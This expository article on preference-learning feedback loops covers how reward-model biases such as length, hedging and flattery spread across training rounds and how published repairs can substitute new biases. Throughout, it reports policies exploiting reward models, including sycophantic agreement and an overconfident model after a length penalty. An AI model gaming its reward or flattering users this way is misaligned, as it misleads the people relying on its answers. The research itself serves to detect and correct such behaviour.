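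The researchers found three possible outcomes:

- If both sides have the same favourites, only those remain.
- If their favourites overlap, only the overlap remains.
- If their favourites don't overlap, only the owner's favourites remain, and among these the ones that the public likes best.

They also proved that when the two sides have different favourites, no loop of this kind can have all three of these desirable properties: keeping the outputs that only one side likes best, giving both sides equal influence, and reaching the same result from every starting point.

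In the third outcome, the owner wins only if its choice affects the next model more than the public's does. If both sides choose from very many candidates and each round starts from what the public kept, each round multiplies an output's weight by exp(r_owner) · exp(r_public), whoever picks first. An output that scores 0.8 with both sides would then eventually replace one that scores 1 with the owner and 0 with the public.

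The text experiment doesn't settle this. Falahati and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 repeatedly on sentences picked by length. When the owner and the public both wanted four words, the outputs reached that length within ten rounds. When the public wanted at least five words and the owner wanted fewer, the outputs stabilized at around four. The paper gives the owner's preferred range as 1–3 words in the description of the experiment but 3–4 words in the results. Four words would support the theory if the range was 3–4, but would be a compromise if it was 1–3.

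### Why real training is harder to model

These models have one or two preferences, whereas a chatbot's training combines many rewards, and a small change in their weights can determine whether a trait spreads or declines. In the earlier illustration of the GPT-4o update, flattery lost points overall when user ratings had a weight of 30%. At 40%, it would gain 0.02 points and start to spread. Outsiders rarely know these weights, and the rewards change whenever developers retrain a reward model on the latest policy's answers.

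The theory also generally assumes that training can change the probability of each output separately. In a neural network, training on one kind of prompt changes answers to others, by an amount that depends on the model's history, as the goblin experiments by Zhao, Wu and colleagues showed. A forecast would need a rule for this transfer, and so far researchers have only correlations from small models.

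Real training doesn't proceed in separate rounds either. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause of the goblins, so a correction could come too late for a whole generation of models. A new model may also learn from the outputs of several earlier ones, in which case how often it shows a trait depends on more than the latest value of p.

Repeat measurements of people's preferences are rare, but *PRISM-X* (2026) provides one. About 22 months after 530 people had described how they wanted an AI to behave, 92% of them agreed that the description still represented their preferences. This counts against rapid drift, at least in broad principles. But the participants saw their old answers before responding, which may have encouraged them to agree. People can also keep the same principles while their choices between particular AI answers change. The interval was long compared with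 development cycles, since OpenAI went from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 in about half a year.

People are hard to study over many rounds, so experiments use automated substitutes. Ferbach and colleagues and Wei and colleagues used image or text classifiers, Zhang and colleagues scored the colour of pictures, and Falahati and colleagues counted words. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 Nano play 100 people who repeatedly consulted an adviser, and their opinions converged. ChatGPT's users complained online about goblins, but none of these substitutes gets tired of a joke or complains about it.

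Developers could fill some of these gaps with their own records, but they publish little. Predicting the outcome in even the two-type example requires four numbers: the trait's starting share, its win rate, the share of training data that comes from earlier models, and the number of rounds. OpenAI's account of the goblins contains none of them.

### What can be forecast

The direction of drift is the easiest thing to forecast. If a trait wins more than half of the comparisons between otherwise similar outputs, and the next model is trained on the winners, the trait will tend to spread. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), participants chose between versions of a text with more or fewer of the words that training on human feedback had probably made more common. They preferred the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time. In the two-type example without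 reference data, a trait with this win rate would rise from 1% to only 1.6% in ten rounds and take about 98 rounds to pass 50%.

However, an average may not hold for a particular word. When the text contained "nuanced", participants chose the version with more of the promoted words only 46.6% of the time, a rate that would make a trait decline. The researchers hadn't planned to analyse this word separately, so the result needs confirmation. They suggest that participants may have noticed "nuanced", and a word can lose its advantage once people start to notice it.

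The direction of reference data's effect is also predictable. In the two-type example, adding data from a source without the trait slows the trait's spread and lowers its final share, and the image experiments show the same pattern. The exact amount needed depends on the win rate and can change sharply near 2qη = 1.

Which trait will spread is much harder to forecast, partly because of chance. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, analysed what happens when a simple text model learns from its own outputs and nobody prefers one word to another. A rare word's expected share stays the same, but the word is missing from a batch of M words with probability

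(1 − p)^M.

A word that makes up one in every 10,000 words has a 37% chance of being absent from a batch of 10,000. In the simplest models, an absent word can never return, because these models give unseen words a probability of zero. Large language models give every word some probability, so a lost word can reappear.

Chance affects favoured traits too. Suppose that a trait appears in a single training example and that each example leads to an average of 1.2 examples in the next round, with the usual random variation. A standard calculation gives the trait a 69% chance of disappearing before it becomes common. If ten equally favoured metaphors each start with one example, about three will survive, and nobody can predict which ones.

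The timing and final extent of a habit are also hard to forecast, because small measurement errors grow with every round. A developer who observes a 60% win rate in 400 comparisons has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. If a trait starts at 1% and there is no reference data, win rates of 55% and 65% lead to shares of 1.1% and 1.3% after one round, but 6% and 72% after twenty. Forecasts are therefore most useful for the next round, and developers need to measure the trait and its win rate again before each new forecast.

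## Which repairs work, and what new biases do they bring?

Developers who know that a reward model favours a useless trait can change the preference data, the reward model or the training objective. Most of these repairs reduce the trait they target. But the policy still learns whatever the corrected reward favours, so a repair can make another unwanted trait more common or remove a useful one.

### Changing the preference data

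Filtering suits traits that are easy to recognise, such as the creature words that OpenAI removed from its training data. Length can't be filtered out, because every answer has one, so developers who want to reduce length bias often balance the data instead. They discard comparisons until the longer answer wins as often as the shorter one. If the longer answer won 596 of 1,000 comparisons, they would drop 192 of those wins.

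Singhal and colleagues tried this on the three datasets in which they had found longer answers winning more often. Lamparth and colleagues summarise the results in a survey of published repairs:

| Dataset | Accuracy lost by the reward model | Correlation of reward with length | New policy's win rate against ordinary PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 8.9 points | 0.72 → −0.13 | not reported |
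| Stack Exchange | 8.1 points | 0.55 → −0.09 | 57% |
| Artificial conversations | 6.9 points | 0.67 → 0.62 | 44% |

Some loss of accuracy is expected, because length helps predict raters' choices and the reward model can no longer use it. But on the artificial conversations, the reward model lost accuracy and still depended on length almost as much as before. Balancing can also penalise length where it is useful. Bu and colleagues (2025) found that balancing more than doubled the error rate on prompts for which raters wanted the longer answer. After PPO, their judge preferred the balanced policy in 25% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 45%.

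Adding comparisons sometimes works better than discarding them. *RRM* (2025) pairs prompts with answers written for other prompts and labels those answers as losers, so a reward model can't do well by recognising a polished style alone. Using this reward model's scores for DPO raised a policy's win rate, statistically corrected for length, from 33.5% to 52.5% on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an LLM judge. But the reward model's accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

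Reweighting comparisons can also introduce a new bias. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reweighted the Skywork comparisons to make a reward model less sensitive to style. The model's accuracy on one set of easy safety questions fell by 44 points. The researchers traced the drop to pairs in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. With less weight on those pairs, the reward model favoured refusing harmless requests.

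### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues developed a repair for reward models that are already trained. Let h be the internal state at the end of an answer, just before the layer that outputs the score. They collect examples with and without a trait, such as the same answer with and without "I'm not entirely sure", and compute the direction

p = (mean of h with the trait − mean of h without it), scaled to length 1.

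They then replace h with

h′ = h − α · (p · h) · p.

The product p · h measures how far the internal state extends in the direction of the trait, and setting α = 1 removes that part entirely. To remove several traits, the method first makes their directions perpendicular to one another.

If the last layer is linear, with r = w · h + b, the repair changes the score by −α · (p · h) · (w · p). For example, if a hedged answer has p · h = 2 and w · p is −0.8, hedging lowered its score by 1.6 points, and the repair with α = 1 restores them. Developers don't need to know in advance how large the bias is or how it depends on the wording.

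The method reduced three biases:

- **Length.** The gap between short and long correct answers in school mathematics shrank without a loss of accuracy on the short ones. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between DeBERTa's rewards and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. For the leading Skywork model it rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, because the repair removed a penalty on long answers.
- **Hedging.** All five reward models penalised doubt less. They still tended to prefer direct answers on questions they had ranked correctly, but now preferred hedged answers on questions they had got wrong.
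- **Position.** Accuracy varied significantly less with the position of the correct option in three of the models.

The strength of the repair matters. In the test with confidence labels, removing the full direction raised the correlation between the favoured label and accuracy from 0.18 to 0.39 for the larger Qwen-based model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the leading model. At half strength, the leading model's correlation stayed at 0.35. At 1.5 times full strength (α = 1.5), the correlation was close to zero for every model.

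Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% when the researchers removed all three biases together. They concluded that the repair did no significant harm, but their test allowed a loss of up to 5 points, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

They also used the repaired models to pick the best of 64 answers. For four reward models, the answers chosen with the length repair won 51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons against the original choices, but for the AllenAI model they won only 46.2%. Average accuracy in school mathematics rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa, as the other four models changed by at most 0.2 points.

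The method works when a trait means much the same thing in every prompt and examples can isolate it. Agreement with the user doesn't fit this description, because it is desirable when the user is right and harmful when the user is wrong. If one direction represents both kinds of agreement, removing it reduces both. Every setting Fein and colleagues tried that reduced agreement with mistaken users also reduced agreement with correct ones or caused some other harm. They expect similar trouble with the preference for familiar writing styles, since style is hard to separate from content and its effect varies with the prompt.

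Other kinds of sycophancy may be easier to separate. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) used a reward model's internal state to estimate how flattering a comment on a poem was, then subtracted that estimate from the reward. With one reward model, choosing among more candidates made the selected comments more flattering before the correction and less flattering after it. The researchers didn't measure the quality of the comments.

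### Other changes to the reward model

Huang and colleagues (2025) correct the scores without using the model's internals. They fit a curve that predicts reward from length across many prompts, then subtract the predicted reward from each score. Lamparth and colleagues tested this on the same five reward models. The average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts combined, but rose from 0.10 to 0.12 among answers to the same prompt.

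This can happen because some prompts have both longer answers and higher scores. Suppose that answers to a recipe request average 350 words and score about 5, while answers to a yes-or-no question average 100 words and score about 0. The fitted curve rises by about 2 points per 100 words, even if length doesn't affect the reward model's scores within each prompt. Subtracting the curve then lowers a 400-word recipe's score by 2 points relative to a 300-word one. Best-of-N and GRPO compare answers to the same prompt, so this penalty would affect their comparisons. With the AllenAI model, the correction reduced best-of-64 accuracy in school mathematics from 71.5% to 67.9%.

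A reward model can also have two outputs, one trained to correlate with response length and the other trained not to. Developers discard the length output before training the policy. *ODIN* (2024) introduced this method and reported better policies at equal length. Bu and colleagues found no advantage when they repeated it with other data. They got better results by keeping the length output and learning how much weight to give it for each prompt. Their judge preferred the resulting policy in 37% of comparisons and the ordinary policy in 28%.

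Information-theoretic training aims to remove relationships that a correlation would miss. If a reward model favours both very short and very long answers, the correlation with length may be zero even though length affects the score. Mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, would still detect this. In outline, training maximises

I(reward; human choice) − λ · I(reward; unwanted trait),

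where I is mutual information and λ sets how strongly to discourage the trait. Researchers have to estimate these quantities, and the method still needs a list of unwanted traits. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2026) reports better performance overall, but Lamparth and colleagues point out that its experiments don't separate the removal of bias from general improvement.

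Developers can also train an ensemble of several reward models and average their scores, without first listing the biases they want to correct. If each model's error is a shared part plus an independent part with a standard deviation of 1, averaging five models reduces the standard deviation of the independent part to 0.45 and leaves the shared part unchanged. Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) found that ensembles selected better answers than single models did, but shared faults remained, including a preference for longer summaries. An ensemble of the five open reward models would still penalise hedging, because all five penalise it.

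Weight averaging combines the parameters of several related reward models into one model, which takes less compute to run than an ensemble. Like an ensemble, it can't be expected to remove a bias that all the models share. In the four-round simulation described earlier, it brought no benefit with the smaller reward models.

### Changing the training objective

Raising the KL coefficient β weakens every behaviour that the reward encourages, including the good ones. Going from β = 0.1 to 0.2 means that a half-point bias multiplies the odds of a response by 12 instead of 148, but a one-point advantage in quality multiplies them by 148 instead of about 22,000. Ye and colleagues (2025) describe the same dilemma for DPO with unreliable feedback, where a penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimisation also prevents the policy from unlearning mistakes made in SFT.

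Reward shaping transforms the scores before training, for example by squeezing them into a limited range. With the function σ from the Bradley–Terry formula, a rise from 1 to 1.5 becomes a gain of 0.087, while a rise from 5 to 5.5 becomes only 0.003. Raising an already high score therefore adds little reward, which discourages extreme forms of reward hacking. Yet a bias at ordinary scores remains, because the transformation handles half a point earned by flattery in the same way as half a point earned by a better explanation. Foresighted policy optimisation, discussed earlier, also adjusts the reward, but to account for later retraining.

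A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each word or token. Park and colleagues (2024) added one to DPO, and their policies produced shorter answers, but in one summarisation setting the win rate fell from about 56% to 45%. They described the fall as not statistically significant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant.

Shapira and colleagues designed a penalty with a more precise aim. When a user is mistaken, training shouldn't make agreement more common than it was in the starting model. Of all the policies that meet this condition, they chose the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce. Training towards it requires subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of every answer that agrees with the mistake. For a single prompt, the amount follows from the amplification formula, because it has to cancel the growth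 in the odds of agreement:

penalty = β · log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if m₁ is smaller than m₀.

As before, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r / β) over agreeing and correcting answers. In the earlier example, where training with β = 1 raised agreement from 50% to 70%, a penalty of 0.83 would keep it at 50%. With β = 0.25, no penalty is needed because agreement falls without one.

To use this penalty, developers have to know which users are mistaken and which answers agree with them. The penalty also preserves whatever sycophancy the starting model had. And by making corrections more common, it promotes other traits that corrections tend to share, such as a colder tone.

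### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues call this kind of side effect reward bias substitution, meaning that a repair for one bias leads the policy to exploit another. To test for it, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using the leading Skywork reward model and the reward

r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens) / 100.

The experiment used four runs of 600 steps at each of λ = 0, 4 and 8, with a KL coefficient of 0.02. At λ = 8, an answer 50 tokens shorter gains 4 points. The table gives averages over the four runs. Stated confidence is the probability the model gave that its answer was right on TriviaQA, a set of open questions about general knowledge.

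| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

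The penalty shortened answers as intended, but at λ = 8 it also made the model less accurate on open questions and more confident in its answers. Training without the penalty caused neither change. The multiple-choice test showed no problem. The evidence for these effects is weaker at λ = 4, and the results on sycophancy show no clear trend.

The model's overconfidence, measured as confidence minus accuracy, grew from 24 to 43 percentage points, mainly because accuracy fell by 15 points while confidence rose by only 4. The 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 is wide, from 29% to 52%.

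Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, which takes extra words, while the reward model already favoured confident answers. This is plausible, but they did not measure whether the reward model gave confident answers higher scores as training went on, or check whether the policy refused more questions. They tested one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts.

Side effects can differ between models. Miao and colleagues (2025) used a similar length penalty with PPO on three other language models. The policies' win rates still fell late in training, and the remaining problem appeared to be excessive refusals.

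Shorter answers could also be more sycophantic in some settings. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 answers by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's actions were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the prompt. This correlation is a reason to check whether shortening an answer makes it more sycophantic, but it doesn't show a causal effect.

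### What can happen after a repair

The effect of a repair depends on how a policy trained with it differs from one trained without it, both in true reward and in unwanted traits that the repair did not target.

| True reward | Other unwanted traits stay the same | Another unwanted trait changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful repair | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
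| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

A repair may overcorrect because it is too strong, in which case a weaker version would help, or because it removes something useful that even a weaker version would remove. The outcome can also depend on whose judgements developers use to estimate the bias, so a repair based on human judgements may work when one based on an LLM's judgements fails.

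### Why a fixed set of answers is not enough

Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed from a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful repair from the other outcomes, even if researchers know the true reward of every answer. A small example with two correlated traits shows why.

Suppose that people want only quality, q, but the reward model also favours length, ℓ, and a confident tone, c:

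r = ℓ + c + q.

A repair removes length exactly, leaving c + q. Let each of the three vary in the starting model's answers according to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and let β = 1. Training then raises the average of each one by the sum of its covariances with the terms in the reward. If length has a correlation of ρ with confidence and κ with quality, and the latter two are uncorrelated, the increases are:

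| | Without the repair | With the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 1 + ρ | 1 |
| Quality | 1 + κ | 1 |

The repair therefore changes confidence by −ρ and quality by −κ. When long answers tend to hedge, ρ is negative, and rewarding length had been holding confidence down. Removing that reward lets confidence rise. Here are the results for four starting models:

| Starting model | ρ | κ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
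|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful repair |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Length falls by 1 in all four cases. Suppose a benchmark scores one fixed set of answers with the reward model before and after the repair. Those answers, their scores and their true quality don't depend on the starting model, so every statistic calculated from them is the same in all four cases and can't show which outcome will follow.

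The proof uses the same construction, but with a positive correlation between the two unwanted traits, so the second one falls after the repair. Under the researchers' definition, any change in another unwanted trait is substitution, even a decrease. The example above uses a negative correlation to show that the argument also covers cases where the second trait becomes more common.

The proof applies only when the fixed answers come from a source other than the starting model, as they usually do in benchmarks. If they come from the starting model, developers can weight each one by exp(r / β) to estimate what training would do. This estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy favours answers that the starting model rarely gives. The proof also shows only that a benchmark can fail in this way, not how often it does.

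According to a second theorem, measuring the true reward and the unwanted traits in both policies' answers is enough to identify the outcome. The theorem follows almost directly from how the researchers defined the outcomes, but it is useful in practice because it shows what to measure.

### Thirty published repairs

Lamparth and colleagues looked for this evidence in 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning, and none provided all of it. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, judging by the available measures. Two of the five were counted because of the researchers' own tests, and one of those two was the method of removing directions, which some of the researchers had helped develop. Another twelve works reported better policies but didn't adequately track traits other than the targeted one. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate the repair's effect on the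 quality of a policy's answers.

Many of the repairs in the survey may have worked, but the published results are also compatible with a new bias that nobody measured. None of the studies measured the trained policy's confidence, so they would have missed the problem in the GRPO experiment.

### The recommended test

For anyone who claims to have repaired a reward model, Lamparth and colleagues recommend the following:

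1. Take at least two starting policies from different model families. Use the reward model with and without the repair on each, through best-of-N or a short run of PPO or GRPO.
2. Compare the resulting answers for true reward, using a judge that doesn't share the reward model's criteria.
3. Measure several unwanted traits in the same answers, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
4. Report how widely the scores vary before and after the repair, since their scale affects training even when the rankings stay the same.
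5. If the true reward hasn't risen, try weaker versions of the repair to find out whether it was too strong or removed something useful.

The test takes 16 training runs, four for each combination of two starting policies and two versions of the reward, and testing a weaker repair would add more. The researchers ran their own experiments with small models on single rented GPUs, but the test would cost much more for a commercial model. Best-of-N is cheaper because both versions of the reward model can score the same answers, but it can only select from what the starting policy already writes.

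The test can't detect a new bias in a trait that nobody measures. Measuring more traits helps but also produces more false alarms. With 20 independent traits and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to change when none has. The test also compares averages, so it would miss a policy that became more confident when wrong and equally less confident when right. It also needs a measure of true reward, which for open-ended writing usually relies on judgments from people or another model with biases of its own.

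### The case for repairing one trait at a time

Developers may reasonably accept a contaminated success, in which a repair improves answers overall but makes one fault slightly worse while greatly reducing another. In tests by Shen and colleagues (2023), people preferred a policy trained with a length repair over the ordinary one in 57% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win, and its answers were shorter. Their method used a small additional model to absorb the length bias during training and discarded it before PPO.

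Some biases may also decline together. Beigi and colleagues (2026) found that a policy trained to exploit either sycophancy or a preference for length also became better at exploiting the other. If the two biases share a cause inside the reward model, correcting one could reduce both, although the experiment did not test this.

Even an incomplete repair can make a large difference, because training amplifies the bias exponentially. At β = 0.1, if a repair cuts a trait's reward bonus from 0.5 points to 0.1, a trait that starts in 1% of answers ends up in about 2.7% of them instead of 60%.
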